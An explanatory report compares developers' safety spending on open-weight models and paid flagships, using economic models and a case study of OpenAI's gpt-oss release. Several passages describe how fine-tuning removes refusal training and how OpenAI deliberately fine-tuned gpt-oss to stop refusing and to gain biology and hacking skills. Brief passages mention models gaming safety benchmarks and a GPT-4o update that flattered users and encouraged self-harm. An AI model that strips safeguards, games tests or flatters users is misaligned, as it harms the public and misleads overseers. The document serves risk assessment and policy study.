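# Do AI developers spend more on the safety of open-weight models or of their paid flagships?

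## What counts as safety spending, and what outsiders can see of it

AI developers offer large language models to the public in two main ways. They can keep a model on their own computers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface, usually for a fee. Or they can publish its weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn an input into an output, so that anyone can download and run it. People can misuse either kind, for instance to write malware or to get help with a biological weapon, and developers put money, staff time and computing power into preventing that. It is not obvious which kind should get more of this effort. Developers cannot recall published weights, which is a reason to do a lot of work before release, though they also earn little from a free download and so have reason to do less.

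No developer appears to publish a safety budget for any single model, so outsiders can't compare spending directly. The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI postponed its free gpt-oss models for safety work, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing the weights. But Google's Gemma and Microsoft's WizardLM-2, both free to download, were released after lighter checks, and OpenAI has also held back a paid model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. At most, the evidence suggests that some developers add steps before an open release that a hosted model would not need, while safety work on the paid model probably costs more in total because the developer keeps policing it for as long as it sells access.

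### Open weights and hosted services

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, orders the ways of releasing a model by how much access they give. At the lowest level, the public has no access. The next levels are access through an app, access through a programming interface, and an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Above these, the developer publishes the weights, and at the highest level it also publishes the training data and code. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted service gives access to a model that stays on the developer's computers. A developer's flagship is its most capable paid model, and people can normally use it only through such a service.

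Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Meta's Llama models, for example, have restrictive licences, and Meta does not release the code used to train them. The licence matters less for safety than one might hope. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it.

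A model can also be released in more than one way at once, so it can be both open and paid. A developer may sell hosted access to a model whose weights it gives away, and customers may well pay because running a large model takes expensive hardware. The developer may still employ people to watch for abuse on its own service, but that work protects less than it would for a closed model, because a user whom the developer bans can download the same model and keep using it.

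### What a developer gives up with the weights

When a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can search all requests for signs of abuse and close the accounts responsible. OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was collecting views on open weights. Together with Microsoft, OpenAI had detected and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. It wrote that disrupting them "would not have been possible" if it had released the weights widely, since the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

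OpenAI was selling access to those same models, so the comment also defended its business. But readers don't need to take OpenAI's word that a company cannot read requests typed into a machine it does not control. The comment gives no estimate of the harm the disruption prevented, so the example doesn't show how much the disruption was worth.

A hosted service can run separate programs that filter what users ask and what the model answers, but, as with monitoring, the developer can't enforce this on someone who has downloaded the weights. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, chiefly a habit of refusing dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues explain that an attacker can undo this safety training with more training, or optimise the model for the harmful task directly. Users can also weaken the safeguards accidentally. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning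 users did this through fine-tuning that looked harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

If someone finds a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards), the operator of a hosted service can repair the one copy that everybody uses. The developer of an open model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch, and products that other companies have built on the old version keep its flaws.

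When developers release a model's weights, the loss that people mention most is the ability to withdraw the model. Özcan and colleagues say there is "no undo button", which is slightly too strong. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people get their copies, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers. It does little against a determined person who saved a copy or knows where to find one. An open release may also make the flagship less safe, since attackers can study the open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

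A developer can delay these losses by widening access in steps, a practice known as staged release. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions and releasing the full weights only after it had seen no significant misuse. With GPT-3, a much stronger model, it sold access through a programming interface instead, partly so that it could respond to misuse and partly, it said, because the income would help pay for its research and safety work.

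### Spending before release and after it

Safety spending, in the broad sense, is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer devotes to preventing harm from a model, plus any launch delay it accepts for that purpose. It covers pre-release work, such as testing, safety training and review, and post-release work, such as monitoring, account bans, filters and fixes. Publishing the weights shifts the balance between the two, because a developer can do the post-release work only while it controls access to the model.

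Most of the advice on open-weight models is to concentrate safety work before release. Bengio and colleagues say developers should run the tests they would run on a closed model, plus others, because attackers can fine-tune what they download. In its comment, OpenAI similarly asked for tests on maliciously modified versions of the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also encourages open-weight developers to put safeguards in place before release, since they will have trouble monitoring misuse afterwards.

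A developer that followed this advice would spend more before releasing an open model than before launching a closed model of equal ability. But the flagship usually is not of equal ability. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and a company's own open model may trail its flagship by more or less than that. A weaker model may need fewer checks if its marginal risk is small, meaning the risk that it adds to what existing models and tools already allow. (The same authors warn that many small additions can pile up into a large one.)

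The total can then come out differently from either part. Take some invented figures. A developer spends 12 million dollars on the safety of an open model before release and 1 million a year afterwards, to police its own hosted copy. On its flagship it spends 10 million before launch and 8 million a year afterwards. On launch day the open model has cost more. After a year the flagship has, by 18 million to 13 million, and it overtook the open model after about three and a half months. In general, if $P$ is the spending before release, $q$ the yearly spending after it and $t$ the time in years, the open model stays ahead only while

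$$P_{open} - P_{flagship} > t \times (q_{flagship} - q_{open}).$$

The right-hand side grows as long as the flagship stays on sale, and $q$ is larger for a popular flagship because there is more traffic to screen. So a developer can truthfully say it took more care than usual over an open release even if it spends most of its safety money on the flagship.

The comparison also depends on whether safety spending is measured in dollars or as a share of a model's cost. In its comment, OpenAI said that for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, assessing catastrophic risks adds no more than a small fraction to that cost. For small training runs, it said, the same assessment could take a substantial part of the budget. A developer can therefore spend less on safety for a small open model than for a flagship, but spend a larger share of the model's cost. Launch delays are also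 hard to compare, because a month's delay loses little revenue if the model would have earned little anyway.

A closed model is also worth stealing, and Bengio and colleagues say that protecting it properly would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer needs to protect them from theft. Theft protection could be classed as either safety or ordinary business security, but counting it as safety adds only to the flagship's total.

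### The missing budgets

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closest to publishing a figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company tracks the uses of its computing power, among other things. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development computing in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company as saying it chose this measure because computing power is among the inputs that outsiders could most easily verify.

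The number is useful, but it covers the whole company, so it can't show whether more is spent on open models or flagships. It also covers only one week and leaves out salaries. Because it is a share of research computing, it presumably excludes the filters that run on customers' traffic, which may be a large part of the cost of keeping a flagship safe.

Even a willing company would struggle to break down its safety spending by model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. Much safety work also serves several models. Suppose a team spends a year teaching a flagship to refuse questions about nerve agents, and the developer uses the same method and data for an open model. An accountant could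 charge the year to the flagship, to both models equally or in proportion to their sales, and the choice would change how spending on the two models compares.

People also disagree on what to count. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can also make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability work so that governments or companies could limit it. They concede that no definition will be perfect because the boundary is fuzzy, and they prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work, which would make safety look like a smaller share of any company's spending. The economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a narrow definition of safety investment that includes only the data firms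 collect for safety training. It leaves out the cost of delaying a launch or employing a team to ban abusive accounts.

Other company-wide figures are weaker still. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, but a pledge is not a record of spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted publications instead, using a language model to judge from their titles which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. A reader's comment on the study pointed out that the companies keep most of their work on making language models more capable private, so safety work makes up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do.

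Better figures may come if companies adopt a proposal by Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Under it, they would regularly report how they divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch what such a report might look like. Their made-up example gives 4 percent to programs that screen traffic and, on a separate line, another 4 percent to research other than capability research, which would help to separate post-release work from the rest. However, these categories cover a whole company, so they would not show what it spent on one model.

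### Signs that outsiders can see

What remains is indirect evidence, of roughly five sorts.

- Safety delays, meaning postponements that the developer itself puts down to safety work, come closest to a price, because the company gives up time on the market. But outsiders have to take the stated reason on trust, and a company can cite safety when the product is simply not ready.
- The tests that a developer reports having run give a fair idea of which dangers it looked for, and whether it tried a worst-case fine-tuning test (training its own model to be as dangerous as an attacker could make it). They rarely reveal the cost, and good results can mislead: Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that training may have taught models to game the benchmarks on which companies report.
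- Outside testers are a sign that a developer was willing to let someone else find problems, though it usually decides what they see and what they may publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of AI research at the company and not the safety of a model, the testing organisation reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.
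- Release rules, the written conditions that a model must meet before launch, make it possible to check whether a company asks more of open models than of hosted ones on paper. Whether it follows them is another matter. Özcan and colleagues found no way for outsiders to verify this, and noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own rules.
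- Measured safeguard strength is the one sign that outsiders can produce for themselves, by attacking the finished model. It measures the result and not the effort, and the two can come apart: Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added later. The comparison between models is also lopsided, since an attack on a hosted flagship runs into the developer's filters as well as the model, while an attack on downloaded weights meets only the model.

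## Why irreversibility pushes spending up and low revenue pushes it down

Delays and test reports are easier to interpret if we know roughly what a self-interested developer would do anyway. Simple economic models can show how such a developer would spend more on the safety of an open model because its release is permanent, but less because it earns little revenue. They suggest that a developer may delay a release for a long time without taking great care, or spend heavily on safety and still release an unsafe model.

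### The value of waiting

Economists first argued for caution in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area if the consequences are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a Paris ring road that would destroy public forest. According to this argument, planners who go by expected costs and benefits will build too readily because they ignore the chance to learn more and change their minds. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

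Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument with two periods and a choice that always comes out as all or nothing, which fits model weights well. In an invented example, a developer has finished an open model and can publish it this quarter or next. Publishing now is worth $5 million this quarter. After that, the model is worth $30 million if it is sound, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a serious flaw, which would cost the developer $100 million. By the start of next quarter, tests will show whether the model has the flaw.

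If the developer publishes now, it can expect 5 + 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 22 million. If it waits for the tests, it gives up the 5 million but publishes only a sound model, and can expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 million. So it should wait, even though the model is probably fine and publishing immediately would be profitable on average. In general, waiting is better when

$$B < r \times L,$$

where $B$ is the benefit of having the model out during the first period, $r$ is the chance of a serious flaw and $L$ is the loss that a flaw would cause afterwards. Here $B$ is 5 million and $r \times L$ is 10 million. $B$ is small for a model that earns little, so low revenue makes waiting more attractive, even if it makes spending money less so.

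Now suppose the developer only hosts the model and can switch it off if the tests find a flaw. It can launch at once, collect the 5 million and continue only if the model is sound, for an expected 32 million. If a flaw would do little damage in the first quarter, the developer has no reason to wait. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025, when outsiders found that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

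Without tests, either developer would launch immediately and expect 22 million. With them, the open developer can expect 27 million and the host 32 million. The tests are therefore worth up to 5 million to the open developer and up to 10 million to the host, which can act on the results without giving up a quarter's income. In this example, irreversibility makes late testing worthless, because the open developer can't act on a bad result once the weights are out, but it doesn't increase the overall value of testing.

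Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting but does not rule it out. The developer in the example should still publish immediately if the first quarter is worth more than 10 million. Later economists debated whether the result holds when people choose how much to build rather than whether to build. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think it usually does and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. The dispute hardly affects model weights, since publishing them is close to a yes-or-no decision.

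Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann separate knowledge that comes from study, such as research into the medicinal uses of local plants, from knowledge that comes only from going ahead, such as drilling off California to see whether there is oil. Much of what a developer wants to know about misuse is of the second kind. It can measure what a model can do, but it learns what people will do with the model by letting them use it. This favours some release, and the right amount depends on how small a release the developer can learn enough from. A hosted trial serves the same purpose as an exploratory well, which is a good argument for staged release. Yet Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the technical documents for the ten open language models they checked, each the most downloaded 2025 release from a leading organisation.

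### Lasting damage, and who suffers it

A flaw in an open model can embarrass its developer for years. Drawing on two studies from 2025, Casper and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 1.x, an image generator from 2022, among the models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Its developer, Stability AI, could have retired the model if it had kept it on its own computers. A company that has released a model openly can't end the bad press by fixing the problem, and customers may start to doubt its paid products too. This gives the company a reason to spend more on an open model's safety than the model's own revenue would justify.

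However, the original developer may escape much of the criticism if someone removes the safeguards and republishes the model under a new name. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several countries, which makes it hard to work out who is accountable.

Much of the harm also falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The victims are not customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes the problem with a simple formula for what a private laboratory gets out of a release:

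$$U = \pi - \chi J.$$

Here $\pi$ is profit, $J$ is the harm the release causes over time, with later harm counting for less, and $\chi$ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. If $\chi$ is 0.1, the laboratory counts ten cents of every dollar of harm. Commey's formula for society counts the full dollar and also subtracts a one-off loss for releases that nobody can recall. Because it is hard to trace what people do with downloaded copies, publishing the weights may raise $J$ and lower $\chi$, so the harm to the public can grow without much increase in the amount the laboratory bears.

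### How customers pay for safety

A developer can have a commercial reason to prevent harm that it does not suffer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a market in which one developer sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, for example travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays the whole cost. But a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the developer can charge more for it. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee, and the developer gets a share of what the agency gains from the model.

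As an invented example, suppose ten agencies each lose 1 million dollars a year to such mistakes, and the developer could halve the losses by spending 2 million. The agencies would save 5 million in total. If the developer can bargain for half of that saving, it collects 2.5 million and does the work. If it can get only 30 percent, or 1.5 million, it doesn't do the work, even though the developer and the agencies together would have been 3 million better off. That is why the provider in the model may invest too little. A developer that gives its model away collects no fee, so it gets none of the agencies' savings.

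The agencies can also pay for their own safety training. In the model, they do less of it as the developer does more, and competition generally leads them to do more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Their training is a poor substitute for the developer's, which helps every agency rather than just the one that pays for it.

The main analysis leaves competition from open-weight models to future work, though an appendix sketches its possible effects. The agencies can negotiate lower fees by threatening to switch to a free model. The paid developer still invests as much as before, because the threat changes how the two sides divide the gains, not the value of an extra unit of safety. If the agencies do switch, total safety investment is generally lower. But the sketch assumes that the free model comes with no safety investment beyond a basic level, so it isn't evidence that open-weight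 developers invest little. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, which are the main worry about powerful open models.

Some developers of free models do seem to respond to business users. Casper and colleagues mention that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have each released separate filter models to run beside their open ones. All three companies sell computing services or hardware, so they can profit when a business builds on a free model, and that business will want to avoid embarrassing answers. However, these filters protect only people who choose to run them. Customers who pay for safety, directly or indirectly, are mostly paying to avoid accidents, so an open-weight developer needs another reason to spend money on stopping deliberate misuse.

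### A worked example

A small model can show how these pressures combine. It is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A developer chooses how much to spend on safety before release, $x$, in millions of dollars. With no safety work, the chance of a serious flaw is $q$. A flaw costs the developer $H$ million, counting only what it bears itself. Spending reduces the chance of a flaw at a rate $k$, so the developer wants to minimise

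$$x + qH e^{-kx}.$$

The developer should keep spending until another million reduces its expected loss by exactly one million. That gives

$$x^* = \frac{\ln(kqH)}{k}$$

if $kqH$ is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the developer should spend nothing. With $q$ at 0.2, four cases look like this:

| Loss the developer bears ($H$) | Effectiveness of spending ($k$, per million) | Best spending ($x^*$) | Chance of a flaw that remains |
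|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5 | 4.6 million | 2% |
| 300 million | 0.5 | 6.8 million | 0.7% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 6.9 million | 10% |
| 100 million | 0.02 | 0 | 20% |

Tripling the loss raises spending by about half. Making the safeguards less effective raises spending at first, then reduces it to zero. When $k$ is 0.5, each million removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk, so a few million remove most of it. When $k$ is 0.1, each million removes a little under 10 percent. The expected loss at the start is 20 million, so the first million still saves nearly 2 million, and the risk falls so slowly that the next several million are worth spending too. When $k$ is 0.02, the first million removes only 2 percent of the risk, which saves 0.4 million, so the developer spends nothing. With a loss of 100 million, spending peaks at 7.4 million when $k$ is about 0.14 and reaches zero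 when $k$ falls to 0.05.

Publishing the weights can lower the loss $H$, because the model earns less, or raise it, because the damage lasts. It can also lower $k$, because users can remove safeguards. Suppose a flagship is the second case in the table, with a lot of revenue at stake and effective safeguards, and an open model is the third, with less at stake and weaker safeguards. Their developers spend almost the same, 6.8 million and 6.9 million, but the open model is about fifteen times as likely to have a serious flaw, so spending alone doesn't show how safe a model is.

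The example also shows that a developer spends less on safety when more of the harm falls on others. Suppose a flaw would do a billion dollars of damage. A developer that bears a tenth of this has an $H$ of 100 million and, with $k$ at 0.5, spends 4.6 million. It would spend 9.2 million if it bore all the damage, and nothing if it bore a hundredth.

In reality $k$ differs greatly between safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that even the best models trained to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by outside teams. Resisting thousands of steps might not help much, because such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering dangerous science out of the training data works better, and one team did it with less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, though the filter also removed many harmless documents. Removable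 safeguards still have some use. Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove them but that they deter some casual misuse. A sensible developer of open models would therefore move money from refusal training to data filtering, and might get more protection while spending less in total.

For some measures, developers' reports fit the low end of the table. Casper and colleagues checked ten language models and found that no developer described training against tampering. The developers of six models mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and only OpenAI reported testing deliberately tampered versions, for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues call private incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models "currently limited" and describe the research as a risky investment with little reward. Their count covers only what developers wrote down, so some may have done work they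 did not report. Others may have looked at the available methods and reasonably decided that none was good enough to pay for.

A weaker model may also justify less work because its marginal risk is small. In the worked example, $qH$ would be small, and a developer could spend nothing on such a model without being careless. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models. But it also notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing ones. A developer may therefore be assuming that its model is harmless without having checked.

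### Long delays and cheap time

Time is the part of safety spending that outsiders can see best, but a week of delay costs more for some models than for others. Suppose each week of testing removes a fifth of the remaining expected loss, which starts at 20 million dollars. The first week saves 4 million, the second 3.2 million, the third about 2.6 million, and the seventh just over 1 million. A developer that loses 3 million in revenue for every week of delay should stop after two weeks, while one that loses 1 million should stop after seven. Both face the same expected loss and run the same tests, and they give up similar amounts of revenue, 6 million and 7 million. The seven-week delay looks far more careful, but it is longer mostly because each week costs that developer less.

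Open models probably earn their developers less per week. According to two papers cited in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), open models can cost users 70 to 90 percent less than closed models of equal ability. Some of what users pay may also go to other companies, since anyone with enough hardware can host an open model.

Companies release models to win users and prestige as well as revenue (Meta announced in 2024 that people had downloaded its Llama models nearly 350 million times), and a delay can reduce all three. A model that comes out late meets better competitors and will win fewer users. Björkegren also cites evidence from one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative prices and capabilities. If a developer expects to have the best open model for 20 weeks before a rival overtakes it, a five-week delay uses up a quarter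 of its lead. If the rival releases first, most of the prestige may be gone. For a developer that cares mainly about adoption, a week's delay may matter as much as it does for a company with paying customers.

The length of a delay is hard to interpret without some idea of what the developer stood to lose by waiting. A delay is better evidence of care if a rival was about to release something similar, or if the developer can say which tests it ran in the meantime and what it changed as a result. It is weaker evidence if the developer was selling hosted access all along, because it then earns money while it waits and may gain from being the only seller for a while. The developer may also be learning from real users, as staged release is meant to allow, and outsiders will find it hard to tell how much each motive counted.

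Delay also has drawbacks for the public, which a developer can cite in favour of a quick release. Commey's model compares well-resourced attackers with defenders, such as the many volunteers who maintain widely used software. Under its starting values, which are assumed rather than measured, attackers without access to a restricted model take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, about 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack one, so publishing the weights then would help a larger share of the defenders. Casual attackers, who have few other ways to get a comparable model, would gain almost the full benefit of a release. Commey notes that the comparison does not by itself show that releasing is better.

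### The limit of Europe's open-source exemption

Regulation could make up for weak incentives by setting a minimum. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the European Union's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source general-purpose models from part of Article 53, which covers matters such as technical documentation. The exemption does not apply to models that count as carrying systemic risk, roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, and a frontier model is likely to be one of them.

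A company therefore can't avoid the Act's requirements for its most capable model by publishing the weights. The legal difference between open and closed models matters mainly for weaker models, which have fewer dangerous capabilities to test for. Even among these, models with restrictive licences, such as Meta's Llama, may not qualify as open source.

The same minimum will affect the two kinds of model differently. Suppose the law required 5 million dollars of safety work on each model in the worked example. The flagship's developer would change nothing, because it already planned to spend 6.8 million. The open-weight developer whose safeguards hardly worked planned to spend nothing, so it would have to spend 5 million or not release the weights. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, minimum standards never reduce total investment as long as the provider stays in business, but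 very strict ones can drive it out of the market. A free model brings in less profit to cover the cost, so a lower minimum would probably be enough to drive its developer out.

Liability could have a similarly uneven effect. In an appendix to the same analysis, a regulator moves part of the existing liability for accidents from the businesses to the provider. Safety investment stays the same, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. A developer that charges no fee would have to bear the cost itself, which amounts to a larger $H$, and choose between doing more safety work and not publishing the weights.

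## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a safety delay for a free model

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed them to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason was that weights can't be recalled once published. Two days later it released GPT-5, its new paid flagship. OpenAI published a long safety report with each release. Outsiders are unlikely to get a closer comparison, because one company released both in the same week under the same written rules. The open release required safety work that a hosted model would not have needed, but OpenAI probably still did more safety work for GPT-5 in total.

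### Two postponements

Early in 2025 Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that a new approach was "not our current highest priority". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the remarks on his blog. By April 1 the company was promising an open model within months. Its chief operating officer, whom Willison (2025) also quotes, said that startups and developers wanted models they could fine-tune and run on their own machines.

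OpenAI first aimed to release the model before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* reported that on June 10 Altman moved the date to later in the summer because the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing". He never explained what it was, but the reason he gave was about research rather than safety, so this first delay does not count as safety spending.

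OpenAI postponed the release a second time a month later, on Friday, July 11. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed time for "additional safety tests" and a review of high-risk areas. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire it as it regularly does with old hosted models.

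OpenAI had planned to launch the model in the week of July 14 to 18. It launched on August 5, so the safety delay lasted between 18 and 22 days. The total delay, counted from June 30, was 36 days, and attributing all of it to safety would nearly double the real figure.

The three-week delay probably cost OpenAI little revenue because the model was free, though it may have hurt the company's prestige. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, describes the release as a response to growing competition from open models, many of them Chinese, and notes that OpenAI declined to publish comparisons with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models. Two more Chinese rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing. The delay is a more convincing sign of care because OpenAI faced this competition.

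### Training a model to be dangerous

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that these refusal rates describe only the model as released. They therefore fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model themselves, as an attacker might, to test the worst case. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

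In the first stage of the test, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some answers and not others, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Afterwards the model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. In the second stage, they trained one version to search the web for answers to biology problems and gave it specialist material to learn from. They trained another on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers left it out because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

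OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its own best training methods, so most real attackers would probably do worse.

The researchers then compared the altered versions with o3, a leading paid OpenAI model, and with the best open models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss stayed below o3, it was presumably below High as well. The comparison with open models was meant to gauge the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

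The training partly worked in biology. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the approximate level of human experts. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, by one point, and remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests, and the altered versions scored about the same as o3 on average.

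The hacking version hardly improved. On professional-level puzzles it scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues suggest this is because most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and from web searches, whereas the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks and searching rarely helped with them. They estimate that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

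OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed these results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after this training, so it met the absolute standard. Its marginal risk was less clear. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model on the biology tests, but the researchers compared it with rival models as released, without giving them the same training. The comparison therefore overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to the others, which is safer than understating it.

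The delay also reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, without making the model itself safer. SecureBio had found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for its tests. By the time OpenAI finished, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking had come out, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Because small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up, Wallace and colleagues say developers should consider the absolute risk too.

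They also list reasons why they may have underestimated the danger. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a small paid model of similar general ability. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. So putting the data back might not help an attacker much, but the filtering had also done little to make gpt-oss safer. Other teams have had good results from filtering. OpenAI's filtering was less effective, perhaps because halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from.

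### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside expert, to review the fine-tuning method. METR published its own account in October 2025. It had seen an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and records of tests on an altered version of o4-mini, which OpenAI had used to try the method first. It also met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

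OpenAI had let the reviewers recommend only extra tests or ways to draw out dangerous abilities, and only if these concerned catastrophic risks and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days (nearly three weeks). An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions about safeguards. The time limit suggests that OpenAI wanted advice that would fit its release schedule. METR doesn't date the review closely enough to show whether the limit was connected to the July delay, which was about as long.

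METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can correct faulty laboratory procedures. o3 had already passed expert level on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so whether OpenAI classed a model as High could depend heavily on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had been using a version that overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and ran all the models again. It also trained the biology version of gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors, to make sure the model wasn't failing merely for lack of practice. Finally, it built a second test of the same skill from 52 unpublished procedures. All the models scored below the threshold on that test too, which makes the conclusion less dependent on ProtocolQA.

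By METR's count, OpenAI carried out 8 of its 17 recommendations, though METR understood the company to be claiming 9. OpenAI followed five of the seven suggestions for drawing out dangerous abilities, but only two of the six for further tests. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered urgent. It rejected one of the other three urgent recommendations, a proposal to repeat all the tests with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little further gain.

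METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check how well OpenAI ran the test, but not what result would have stopped the release.

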